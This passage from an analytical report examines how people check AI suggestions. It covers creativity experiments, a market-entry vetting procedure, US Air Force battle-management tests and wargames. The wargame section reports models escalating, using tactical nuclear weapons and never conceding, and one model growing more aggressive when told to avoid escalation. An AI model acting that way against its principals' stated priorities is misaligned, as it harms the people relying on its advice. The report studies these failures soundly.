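However, the consultants chose how to work, and only about 34 were centaurs. People who were already good at this sort of case may have felt less need for GPT-4, in which case their accuracy came from skill and not from how they used it. Randomly assigning consultants to the three styles would separate these explanations.

Among self-automators, 44% submitted GPT-4's output without changing a word, which is about 12% of all the consultants who had it. That is more direct evidence of weak checking than the self-reported rise in automation bias in the Aristotle trial, because it records what people did. A firm might not notice, though. Candelon and colleagues point out that somebody who accepts the first answer and somebody who accepts a much-revised one can look identical in data on how often employees accept AI output. (An experiment in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge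 Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* found that a little added friction could make reviewers more accurate.)

### What happens to the skill of checking

The three groups also differed in what they learned. In the researchers' view, centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business problem, while cyborgs maintained their existing expertise and became better at working with AI. Self-automators did none of these, and Candelon and colleagues warn that firms could weaken their own expertise by letting employees work this way.

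That fear is reasonable, but a session of about half an hour can at most show that people failed to learn something, not that they would lose an ability over several years. To measure that loss, researchers would need to test people without AI before and after a long period of using it, and compare them with similar people who had kept working unaided.

Gick and Holyoak's 1983 experiments give an older reason to expect some effect on analogies in particular. Comparing two stories for themselves helped people far more than reading a plain statement of the principle. A manager who reads a model's finished comparisons is much like the people who got the statement. If managers learn which causal features matter partly by building comparisons themselves, a firm that hands this work to a model may slowly weaken the judgment it relies on to check the results. This is an inference from a laboratory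 task, however, and a manager who analyzes 20 of a model's analogies might learn more than one who thinks up 2.

### Ignoring good advice

People also reject advice that they should take, so distrust has risks too. In four of the medical tasks described earlier, doctors mostly kept a wrong diagnosis even after seeing the right one from the AI. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite studies in which managers gave algorithmic advice between 25% and 30% of the weight in their final decisions.

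Whether that is too little depends on how good the advice is. Suppose the drone maker's manager and a model each forecast how many hours clients will fly. Their errors are unrelated and don't lean in either direction. If the manager's typical error is *m*, the model's is *a*, and the model's forecast gets a weight of *w*, the typical error of the combined forecast is

√((1 − *w*)²*m*² + *w*²*a*²).

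When the manager and the model are both typically off by 20%, giving the model a weight of 27.5% produces a combined error of 15.5%. The best weight, 50%, gives 14.1%, so the manager's caution does little harm. If the model is typically off by only 10%, the same 27.5% weight gives an error of 14.8%, compared with 10% for the model alone and 8.9% at the best weight, 80%. The manager still gains from using the model but does worse than the model alone, this time because of too little trust.

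The formula suits forecasts, which people can average. A manager can't adopt 27.5% of an analogy, and has to accept or reject it. But caution can do similar harm in these decisions. The BCG consultants who got the shoe tasks would have lost a large improvement in quality if they had been as suspicious of GPT-4 as the brand case warranted. Dell'Acqua and colleagues argue that people struggle to tell the two kinds of task apart in advance because both seem about equally difficult.

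The form of the advice may affect whether people wrongly reject it or wrongly accept it. The doctors who held on to wrong diagnoses mostly saw answers from simulated classifiers, while the consultants and radiologists who followed bad advice used a language model that could write out its reasons. Moody's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* describes research in which AI beat skilled people at persuasion, though participants talked with it for an average of 14 minutes, more attention than most people give to opposing views. A strategist working through a list with a chatbot might easily spend that long. These studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a firm can't assume its managers will be as stubborn with a chatbot as those doctors were with a classifier.

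## Experiments on the order and form of human checking

People reject good AI advice as well as accept bad advice, so telling managers to be more sceptical may only replace one mistake with the other. A firm has more control over when managers see the AI's suggestions and what they must do before accepting one. Researchers have run several useful experiments on timing, but far fewer on the checks.

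### The same 15 minutes, before or after the screen

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Too Late to Prune*, tested whether a chatbot helps a team more before or after the team compares its ideas and discards most of them. The participants were students at a Chinese university, working in 148 teams of three. Each team had 40 minutes to design creative and feasible products that combined two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar. They spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes on a final review. The chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2, and only the team member who asked a question could see the reply.

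Huang and colleagues randomly assigned the teams to five groups. One had the chatbot only during search, one only during selection, one throughout and one not at all. The fifth had it during search and saw a warning after every reply that the output might be inaccurate and that the team should discuss it. Four experts then scored every proposal without knowing which group it came from. Originality made up 70% of the score, appropriateness (how useful and feasible the product seemed) 15%, and elaboration 15%.

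| Access to the chatbot | Ideas before the screen | Proposals submitted | Submitted text from before the screen | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 2.10 | 22% | 4.39 |
| Search only | 19.8 | 2.87 | 71% | 4.88 |
| Search only, with warning | 13.6 | 2.24 | 51% | 4.71 |
| Selection only | 3.8 | 3.63 | 5% | 4.52 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 2.50 | 32% | 4.87 |

Teams with the chatbot only during selection scored 0.36 points lower than teams with it only during search, a gap of 0.62 standard deviations (*p* = 0.018). Both groups had it for 15 minutes and asked it a similar number of questions. Access during search raised scores by 0.49 points compared with no AI. Access during selection raised them by only 0.13, which could easily be chance, although these teams submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI.

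The late teams largely abandoned the ideas they already had. They used 29% of their questions to ask for new ones, although they had been told to choose among their existing ideas and develop them at this stage. Teams with continuous access had the same chatbot during this stage, but used only 11% of their questions this way and scored as well as the early teams. So having a chatbot during selection did no visible harm to teams that had already used it to search for ideas. The late teams' trouble seems to come from first getting the chatbot after the screening.

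Late suggestions also got less scrutiny. About 10% of what the chatbot wrote for the late teams ended up in the submission without appearing in the team's chat, compared with 4% for the early teams. In those cases, one person accepted the suggestion without giving the other two a chance to discuss it.

The early–late gap remains statistically significant after Huang and colleagues' preregistered correction for multiple comparisons (*p* = 0.048), but not after the stricter corrections they also report. The chatbot's instructions also differed between the two groups, because the software set it to produce ideas during search and to help refine them during selection. This difference may account for part of the gap.

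### Three costs of arriving late

Huang and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model. A team has *n* ideas of its own and may get *a* more from the chatbot, which are just as good on average. It keeps the best *k*. Call the average quality of the best *k* out of *N* ideas *M*(*N*), and the average quality of all ideas *μ*. If the chatbot arrives after the screen, the team adds *r* of its ideas without comparing them with the others. Finally, the team divides its development time *B* equally among its proposals, and a proposal that gets time *e* improves by *h*(*e*). A late chatbot can help with development, which is like having *β* more time. The advantage of early over late access is then

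[*M*(*n* + *a*) − *M*(*n*)] + [*r* ÷ (*k* + *r*)] × [*M*(*n*) − *μ*] + [*h*(*B* ÷ *k*) − *h*((*B* + *β*) ÷ (*k* + *r*))].

The first term is the screening premium, the gain from choosing the best *k* ideas out of a larger pool. The second is the dilution of quality, which occurs because ideas that skipped the screen are only average. The third is the dilution of development, which occurs because more proposals share the same amount of time.

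Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that teams always recognise their best ideas. The best 2 of 4 ideas average 0.70 and the best 2 of 20 average 0.93, so the screening premium is 0.23. If a team with 4 ideas keeps its best 2 and adds 2 unscreened ones, which average 0.50, its average falls from 0.70 to 0.60. Suppose also that development improves a proposal by 0.2 times the square root of its share of the time. Each of 2 proposals then gains 0.14 and each of 4 gains 0.10, so dividing the time among 4 lowers average quality by another 0.04 if the chatbot doesn't help. In total, average quality is about 0.37 higher with early access.

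A sensible team might still add late ideas without comparing them, because comparing them takes development time, which is most valuable near the deadline. In the paper's numerical example, a team stops to compare a new idea only when about half of the selection stage remains. The students also knew that quantity counted a little towards a cash bonus, which gave them a reason to keep extra proposals.

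### Was it the screen?

With a different assumption about how quality varies, Huang and colleagues calculate that a pool of 20 ideas instead of 4 should add 0.46 points, close to the 0.49 they observed. But the calculation assumes perfect screening, and two of their results would be odd if students were good at picking their best ideas. Proposals from before the screen scored no higher than proposals from after it. The late teams also threw away nearly everything they had chosen and still did no worse than teams without AI.

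The early teams also don't seem to have been much choosier than teams without AI. About 5.1 of their 19.8 ideas reappeared in the submission, compared with 1.2 of 3.9. In the example above, the best 5 of 20 ideas average 0.86 and the best 1 of 4 scores 0.80, so the premium would be only 0.06. This may understate the premium, because teams could have merged several ideas into one proposal. The early teams may also have succeeded because the chatbot's ideas were better than the students', or because having ideas sooner left more time to develop them. Compared with teams without AI, the early teams improved most on elaboration.

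Which explanation is right matters a good deal for the list-and-check proposal. If the benefit came from screening, people added something by choosing. If it came from better raw ideas, the chatbot might have done as well or better alone. Huang and colleagues had no AI-only group, so their experiment shows that people did better with the chatbot than without it (augmentation), but it can't show that the two together did better than the chatbot alone (complementarity).

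The experts also scored creativity, not whether a causal mechanism would work. A drone service with razor-and-blades pricing could score high on originality and detail even if it lost money on spare parts. The closest measure is appropriateness, on which the early teams scored 0.34 points higher than the late ones, but the experts judged it from short descriptions of products that nobody built.

Ten language models also scored the proposals, but their scores did not show the disadvantage of late access. The experts rated teams with early access 0.59 standard deviations above those with late access, whereas the models rated them 0.08 below. One reason for the difference is that the experts marked teams down more for each additional proposal. The models' scores were far more consistent with one another than the experts' were, but that doesn't make them right. A firm that used one chatbot to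 produce ideas and another to score them might conclude that late access worked well.

### Writing one's own ideas first

Early access to the chatbot multiplied the pool of ideas but replaced much of the teams' own thinking, which managers might not want. Teams with early access wrote down only 1.3 ideas of their own before the screen, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI. Two other experiments bear on the suggestion in earlier sections that managers write their own list before they see the model's.

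Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people to think of ideas that supported a health claim, for example that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The other half had to save three ideas of their own before they could use it. People who had AI from the start produced fewer ideas, and their ideas were more similar to the AI's. They also felt less confident in their creativity and took less credit for the result.

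This is a fairly direct test of how writing one's own list first affects the list, but it doesn't test anything beyond that. Qin and colleagues told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were factual, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra ideas were valid. The group that started alone also spent about two minutes longer on the task, which may explain some of its advantage.

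A larger experiment required people to weigh evidence. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people seven documents about a company that had contaminated a town's water. Acting as city council members, participants decided whether to accept the company's offer to address the damage in return for an end to lawsuits. The documents varied in relevance and trustworthiness, and some favoured the offer while others opposed it. Participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. They could question a GPT-4o chatbot about the documents in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout, or not at all.

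| Average essay score | AI first | AI throughout | AI last | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 30 minutes | 4.5 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

An essay earned a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each judgment of a source's trustworthiness, and lost points for fabrications, repetition and writing errors. People given 10 minutes scored higher if they had the chatbot from the start, while those given 30 minutes scored higher if they began alone. This reversal is very unlikely to be chance (*p* < 0.001), although none of the differences between schedules at 30 minutes is significant on its own.

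People who had the chatbot only at the start of the longer session gained little from the 20 minutes they then had to work without it. They and the people with continuous access seem to have stayed close to what the chatbot first gave them. People with continuous access also showed two weaknesses that would be serious in someone whose job is to check. They remembered the main point of only about two of the seven documents, compared with three for people without AI, and they were worse at judging which sources to trust.

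Late access to the chatbot didn't raise the average score above that of people without AI, but it made reasoning less one-sided. Zhi and colleagues measured one-sidedness as the gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer, which was 3.4 with late access and 4.4 without AI. Eight people who had argued only against the offer later added about two arguments in its favour, which also appeared in the chatbot's replies.

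The tasks differed between the two experiments, which may explain why late access appeared harmful in one and helpful in the other. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the teams with late access had already chosen their ideas and then used the chatbot to start again. The essay writers already had all their evidence in the documents and used the chatbot to test a position they had worked out themselves. A manager can take account of both results by writing a list alone, adding the AI's suggestions, and only then screening everything together. None of these experiments tested that full sequence, but it seems the most sensible order when there is enough time.

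### What teams do when they can choose

Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, observed teams that decided for themselves when to ask for help. An impact assessment lists a system's possible benefits and harms, and ways to reduce the harms. Much of the work is asking what could go wrong and how, which is close to causal vetting. In ten workshops with 54 people, teams assessed either a chatbot companion or a system that helps allocate kidneys for transplant. Half the teams had an AI tool.

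For the chatbot companion, the AI-assisted teams listed 48% more benefits, harms and remedies than the teams without AI, and outside raters found the items better on most measures. The remedies, for example, averaged 3.9 out of 5 for plausibility with AI and 3.3 without. For the kidney system, the AI-assisted teams' lists were also longer, but their quality was hardly better. (The paper gives the increase as 22%, although its detailed counts, 138 items against 98, imply 41%.) Govers and colleagues suggest that AI helps most when the team knows enough to put the suggestions in context. If that's right, a drone maker would get the least help from AI when entering an industry it doesn't understand, even though it would need the most help then.

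The evidence for this is thin because the comparison included only six teams for the companion and four for the kidney system. One unusually good team could have changed the result. The raters worked in law or AI engineering, not transplant medicine, so they may also have missed improvements in the medical lists.

The teams preferred to come up with their own ideas first, and mostly turned to the AI when they ran out of ideas or time. Participants had found an earlier version of the tool intrusive because it posted unrequested suggestions every few minutes. One participant in the later workshops said that people became "less critical of what the tool said" when they used it under pressure. Left to themselves, teams may therefore start well by thinking of their own ideas, but then make the mistake of asking the AI for more when they have no time left to check them.

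### Judging before the advice appears

Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a stricter version of starting alone. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who did this were no more accurate than doctors who saw the AI's answer first.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion could even make people too stubborn. Some doctors in Campagner and colleagues' data held on to wrong diagnoses, but every doctor in the data had committed first, so there is no comparison group to show whether doing so made them less willing to switch.

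When an AI suggests analogies, a manager can still judge each one before reading the AI's argument for it. The AI could first supply an unranked list, with one line on each case. The manager would mark each case as promising or not, and only then see the AI's arguments. This would remove the ranking that seems to have misled the radiologists. None of the trials described so far tested this procedure.

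Another option is to require a reason for every decision. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on AI writing suggestions in which 65 students had to accept or reject each suggestion separately and briefly justify each decision in writing. The experiment also included a group that could accept suggestions in bulk, as commercial writing tools usually allow, but an interface problem affected this group, so its results are useful only for a rough comparison of how selective students were. Editing an essay also differs considerably from making strategic decisions. A student can see at once whether a sentence reads better, but a manager can justify an analogy by writing "similar cost structure" without checking anything.

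### Drawing the mechanism and trying to refute it

Drawing a causal diagram takes more than giving a reason, because the diagram has to show each step between the decision and the result. Jain proposes that people and AI systems build such diagrams together and keep them as shared documents that either can edit. Software could then measure how far two diagrams differ, for instance by counting the links to add, remove or reverse to make them match. Jain also suggests asking the person and the AI to predict each other's answers to what-if questions. Neither proposal is backed by an experiment.

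The link-counting measure would not detect the flaw in the razor-and-blade analogy. The diagrams for both businesses have an arrow from wear to profit, so they would look the same unless each arrow had a plus or minus sign. Asking whether the firm would earn more or less if motors wore out twice as fast would reveal the difference more easily.

The workshops run by Govers and colleagues offer a little indirect evidence for diagrams. Some teams used a Futures Wheel, in which people write a change in the middle of a page and add its successive consequences in widening rings. Others imagined the system from the point of view of the people it affected. Both methods did better than unstructured brainstorming, but only two teams used each method, one with AI and one without. The teams were also looking for consequences rather than checking whether an analogy held.

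The Aristotle trial and Gick and Holyoak's experiments both give reasons to be wary of a ready-made causal account, so it seems safer for the manager to draw the diagram first and then ask the AI to find a missing or reversed link.

Naming the evidence that would refute an analogy is perhaps the most attractive check in theory. It gives the manager something to look for outside the conversation, where a fluent reply can't make the analogy seem stronger. For example, if the drone maker expects clients to prefer paying by the hour, it might decide in advance to drop the idea unless at least 3 of its 10 largest clients would sign a trial contract. However, none of the studies discussed so far compared people who wrote down such a test with people who didn't. The check could also fail because a manager who likes an analogy can choose a test it is sure to pass.

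### Separate lists and shorter lists

Keeping the human and AI lists independent is difficult. Qin and colleagues kept the AI from influencing people's first ideas, but didn't keep the two lists separate after that. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot received the team's last 100 chat messages with every question, so the team's thinking could influence the chatbot's ideas. A manager who wants an independent list should start a new conversation and leave out any favourite analogies. Good evidence supports combining independent human and AI judgments statistically, but none of it comes from strategic analogies.

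No experiment has directly tested a limit on the number of candidates, either. Qin and colleagues designed their suggested prompts to return four short ideas at a time to avoid overloading people, but they gave everyone the same prompts. In Huang and colleagues' data, teams with continuous access had 12.5 ideas before the screen and scored as well as teams with early access, which had 19.8. This comparison is suggestive at best because the schedules also differed in other ways.

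The mathematical model gives a better reason to stop early. In the example with quality between 0 and 1, the best 2 of 4 ideas average 0.70, the best 2 of 12 average 0.88 and the best 2 of 20 average 0.93, so the first 8 extra ideas bring about four-fifths of the gain. A manager with half an hour for checking would also have 2.5 minutes for each of 12 analogies, but only 90 seconds for each of 20. If longer checks catch more errors, the shorter list could easily be the better one.

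A general warning seems a weaker safeguard. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, it cut the share of submitted text that closely matched the chatbot's from 65% to 47%. Scores fell by 0.17 points, but this could be chance, since the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 0.49 to a gain of 0.15. There is no sign that the warning helped people judge better which parts of the chatbot's text to use.

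### A vetting procedure for entering a market

Suppose the drone maker is deciding whether to start offering power-line inspections in a neighbouring country now, ahead of its rivals, or wait two years. The procedure below combines the best-supported safeguards with the untested ones that seem most sensible. Nobody has tested the whole sequence. It takes at least a few hours, and for a decision due in ten minutes, Zhi and colleagues' results favour opening the chatbot at once.

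1. The manager writes down the question and three analogies before opening a chatbot. One is the firm's launch at home, where winning the first large client persuaded others to sign. Qin and colleagues' experiment supports this step for producing ideas, and Zhi and colleagues' results point the same way when there is enough time. Neither studied managers.

2. In a new conversation, the manager asks for nine more cases, each with a different reason why entering early did or did not pay. The list includes ride-hailing, the Mexican cement company, and a firm that waited while a pioneer spent years winning over the regulator. Huang and colleagues' experiment supports getting these ideas before the screen. The limit of 12 and the request for different reasons are untested.

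3. Two managers separately mark all 12 cases as promising or not, using one-line descriptions in random order. They then compare their marks and keep any case on which they disagree for a closer look. The evidence here is mixed. Independent judgments often combine well in other fields, but committing first did not make doctors more accurate.

4. The managers draw the causal links for the cases that remain. Ride-hailing rewards early entry because more drivers attract more passengers, who attract more drivers. One electricity company's contract does nothing to improve the service for another, so they reject this analogy. The cement case depends on expensive equipment and a short reach, which leave room for only one supplier in each region. Drones and trained crews are expensive, so the first link holds, but the managers aren't sure about reach. Evidence for this step is indirect and weak.

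5. They write down what would refute the cement analogy, and then look for it. If a rival could serve a region cheaply from a distant base, the first firm to arrive would have no lasting protection. They ask three inspection companies for quotes on a nearby line and a distant one, and the prices hardly differ. They drop the analogy and lean towards waiting. This step has no experimental test behind it.

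6. The manager goes back to the chatbot and asks for the strongest case against waiting. It replies that electricity companies may sign long contracts, so an early entrant could tie up the best clients even without a regional monopoly. This is a new mechanism, so it has to go through steps 4 and 5 before it can affect the plan. Zhi and colleagues' results give some support for using AI late to make an argument less one-sided. The rule that late ideas must pass the same screen follows from Huang and colleagues' mathematical model, but they have not tested it. The managers then ask several electricity companies how long their inspection contracts last. If most run for one year, the firm can afford to wait, but if most run for ten, it has a good reason to enter now.

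## Military planning and crisis decisions

Military staffs listed and screened options long before language models existed. Under US Army doctrine, a staff works out what a mission requires and then develops several courses of action, or outline plans. Each has to be feasible with the time and forces available, acceptable in its risks, suitable for the mission, complete, and distinguishable from the others. The last test rules out plans that differ only in their details. The staff then tests each remaining plan against the enemy's likely responses, compares the results, and recommends a plan to the commander.

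Planners can use a model at several of these steps. The Modern War Institute describes a brigade staff that talked through a defensive plan for 20 minutes, then had an AI tool turn the transcript into a draft order, which took half an hour. This reverses the list-and-check proposal, because the officers supplied the ideas and the tool only wrote them up. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports on a wargame in which AI played the enemy, to test whether experts would find its behaviour realistic. The US Air Force has come closer to the proposal by testing software that writes options for people to choose from.

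### The DASH experiments

In 2025, the Air Force ran three experiments in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Coders from private companies and the Air Force had a week or two to build tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation.

US and Canadian battle managers worked through a simulated battle without the new software, then a similar one with it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that decisions took a seventh of the time with the software. The software produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone, with about the same error rate. Everyone used the software second, so practice may account for some of the gain in speed.

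The second experiment was about choosing a weapon for each target. Major General Robert Claude said that people working without AI produced three options in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used his figures to calculate a 400-fold difference in speed. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, put the difference at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). The software was much faster by either estimate, but the exact multiple depends on what one counts.

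In the third, US, Canadian and British personnel wrote whole courses of action, such as one to protect a disabled Navy ship. The best tool took under a minute, and 97% of its plans were "viable and tactically valid", according to Henley in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. People took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

That gap probably exaggerates the software's advantage. Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the briefing data so that its software could read it. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against people in general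 rather than the best human team. The Air Force doesn't explain in its releases who judged the plans or what counted as viable.

### Plans that could not be carried out

Claude was less enthusiastic about the second experiment than the official releases were. He told reporters that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was an infrared-guided weapon chosen for a cloudy day. The weapon suits the target, but cloud can stop its sensor from working, so the choice is a small example of a failure of causal vetting. The 97% in the third experiment doesn't show that software had overcome this weakness, because the simulation didn't fully include weather and staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand.

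*Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight* describes a planning tool called Donovan that guessed movement times instead of calculating them. A plan based on such a guess could read well and still have a unit arriving hours late.

The software's breadth did help. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he would automatically think of a reconnaissance plane when a space-based system might do the job without putting a crew in danger. But he said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' equipment. People may be least able to check the suggestions that add most to their own lists. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey proposes keeping AI to narrow tasks where operators have a good sense of what the results should look like. That makes checking easier but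 gives up some of the breadth.

### Was there a test of the pair?

The Air Force has published little about how well battle managers using the software checked its options. In the second experiment, the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using software, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The published quality figures cover only the software's output. They don't show which options the battle managers accepted, how many unworkable ones they caught, or how many good ones they rejected.

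Elizabeth Frost, a research psychologist on the project, told the Dayton Daily News that she expects human-machine teams to outperform either people or machines working alone (*Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL*, 2026). This is a prediction of complementarity. If a tool gave one plan per problem and 97% of its plans were sound, then by the earlier formula a checker would have to be more than 32 times as likely to repair a bad plan as to spoil a good one to improve on the tool alone. With ten plans to choose from, the standard is easier to meet, since wrongly rejecting one good plan leaves others.

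A follow-up in May 2026 chained three tools. The first identified possible targets and other entities, the second matched forces to them, and the third wrote courses of action. One captain said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that the software let his team finish five or six assignments in the time that one used to take. The analysis was still under way. Chaining gives errors more chances to enter. If each tool is right 90% of the time, with independent errors that nobody catches, the whole chain is right only about 73% of the time.

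These were mostly tactical problems that an expert could score. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund describes a move towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Those would be closer to strategic decisions and much harder to score.

### How leaders vetted analogies before AI

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong examined the US decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South. He found that the Korean War was the most influential analogy. It implied that the conflict was communist aggression by a northern state against a southern one, that American troops could stop it, and that going too far might bring in China. Khong argues that the analogy helps explain why President Johnson chose gradual escalation over both withdrawal and a harsher air campaign.

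At least one senior official had checked the analogy and rejected it. In October 1964, George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote a memo on why South Vietnam was not Korea. The United States had fought in Korea under a United Nations mandate, for a stable government and a population not yet worn out by war. North Korea had also invaded openly with a large army, whereas the war in Vietnam had grown out of an insurgency. These differences are causal because they affect whether outside troops could succeed. Ball thought France's defeat in Indochina was a better guide.

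In June 1965, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, gave Johnson a memo on the French analogy. He too listed differences, such as France's position as a colonial power and its political divisions at home, and concluded that the comparison was poor. Both men used the same method, each against the analogy he already distrusted. Khong attributes such failures to a psychological tendency to choose analogies by surface similarity and then interpret new information to fit them.

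Richard Neustadt and Ernest May made the method more systematic in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advise decision-makers to write down what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation, and then to list the similarities and differences between it and each analogy that comes to mind. They also recommend asking what new evidence would change the plan, which they call Alexander's question after Russell Alexander, a professor of public health. He asked it in 1976, when US health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic and planned to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. The officials had not specified any such evidence in advance. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, and no pandemic occurred.

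Asking Alexander's question is the same check as writing down what would refute an analogy. Neustadt and May support it with historical cases, not experiments. A model could now produce either Ball's list or Bundy's in seconds, depending on who asked, so an adviser would do better to ask it for likenesses and differences for both wars at once.

### Models and experts in a simulated crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who played a wargame in 48 teams. The game depicted a fictional standoff between a US carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. On the first move, teams recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. On the second, they responded after it had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers also had OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024 simulate whole teams, running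 the game 80 times for each setup.

| | Actions chosen about as often as by experts (of 21) | Chance of aggression on move two after de-escalation on move one |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | – | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 86% |

The experts' 65% could plausibly be anything from 50% to 78%, so GPT-4 may not have differed from them on this measure. The models weren't more aggressive in every choice. On the first move, they were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, though GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting. The game had no best answer, so a difference from the experts isn't necessarily a mistake.

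Two other results are more worrying for a staff that wants a model's advice. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. It made no significant difference whether the researchers described every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath. The simulated players rarely disagreed, and a staff might mistake the options from such a discussion for the work of several people when one model produced them all.

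Models have also escalated when they played the role of countries. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a simulation in which five models chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days. All five escalated at first. Xu and colleagues found similar risks in 12 newer models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

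Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested later models, but without human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The best-known result is the figure in King's College London's headline, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). It covers alerts and posturing as well as explicit threats, but not nuclear strikes, which were also common. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64% and 86% of its games. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, which it did once.

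A critique in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that the study offers little insight into nuclear conflicts that people control. The study also can't show that these models escalate more than people would, because no human experts played the same game. Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that he worries that models already shape what human strategists discuss, though he doesn't expect anyone to give a chatbot control of missile silos.

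His most important finding for that use may be that no model ever chose a concession, even when it was losing. The menu had eight, from a minimal concession to complete surrender. An adviser who checked only a model's recommendations might never see a concession to consider.

### Deference among security personnel

Most direct evidence on automation bias in this field comes from outside the profession. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most prone to over-reliance, which levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public,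 so the pattern may not hold for trained officers. If it does, a short introductory course could make staff more deferential to AI.

The Taiwan game offers less direct evidence, because its experts weren't judging an AI's advice. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the AI weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and also varied how well trained its crew was. Neither detail detectably affected the experts' recommendations. With only 48 teams, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed, but one would hope that professionals would treat an inaccurate weapon quite differently from an accurate one.

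### What time pressure does to the check

During the second DASH experiment, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem from each tool and three minutes to consider them, or about 0.6 seconds per solution. The tools ranked their suggestions, often with reasons, which makes the volume manageable but can also encourage people to look only at the top few.

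Battle managers could instead use the time AI saves to check options more carefully. If AI produced ten options in eight seconds, the rest of the usual 16 minutes would allow about a minute and a half to check each one. In the May 2026 experiment, however, the captain's team used the saved time to complete more assignments. In the business trial described earlier, time limits also removed most of the breadth that AI added.

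Taking time to decide can help in a crisis. President Kennedy's advisers leaned towards an air strike when they first learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, but settled on a naval blockade after several days of argument. Kennedy later said that a decision in the first 24 hours would probably have been less prudent.

A deadline can also change a model's behaviour. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time, but in games with a deadline it did so every time. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change, and there were few games. If the effect is real, a staff that tried out the model in unhurried exercises would learn to expect more restraint than it would show in an emergency. GPT-5.2's opponents made a similar mistake. Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of failing to follow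 through on threats and predicted a conventional attack on the same turn that GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one.

### What "human involvement" commits a state to

Official commitments specify who makes a decision more clearly than how they should make it. The January 2023 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It governs weapons, so it does not obviously cover software that only drafts plans. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review goes further by committing to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Because it includes "informing", the commitment covers the advice a president receives as well as the order.

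In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Talks since then have covered more topics but produced less in writing. In September 2026, according to Axios, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

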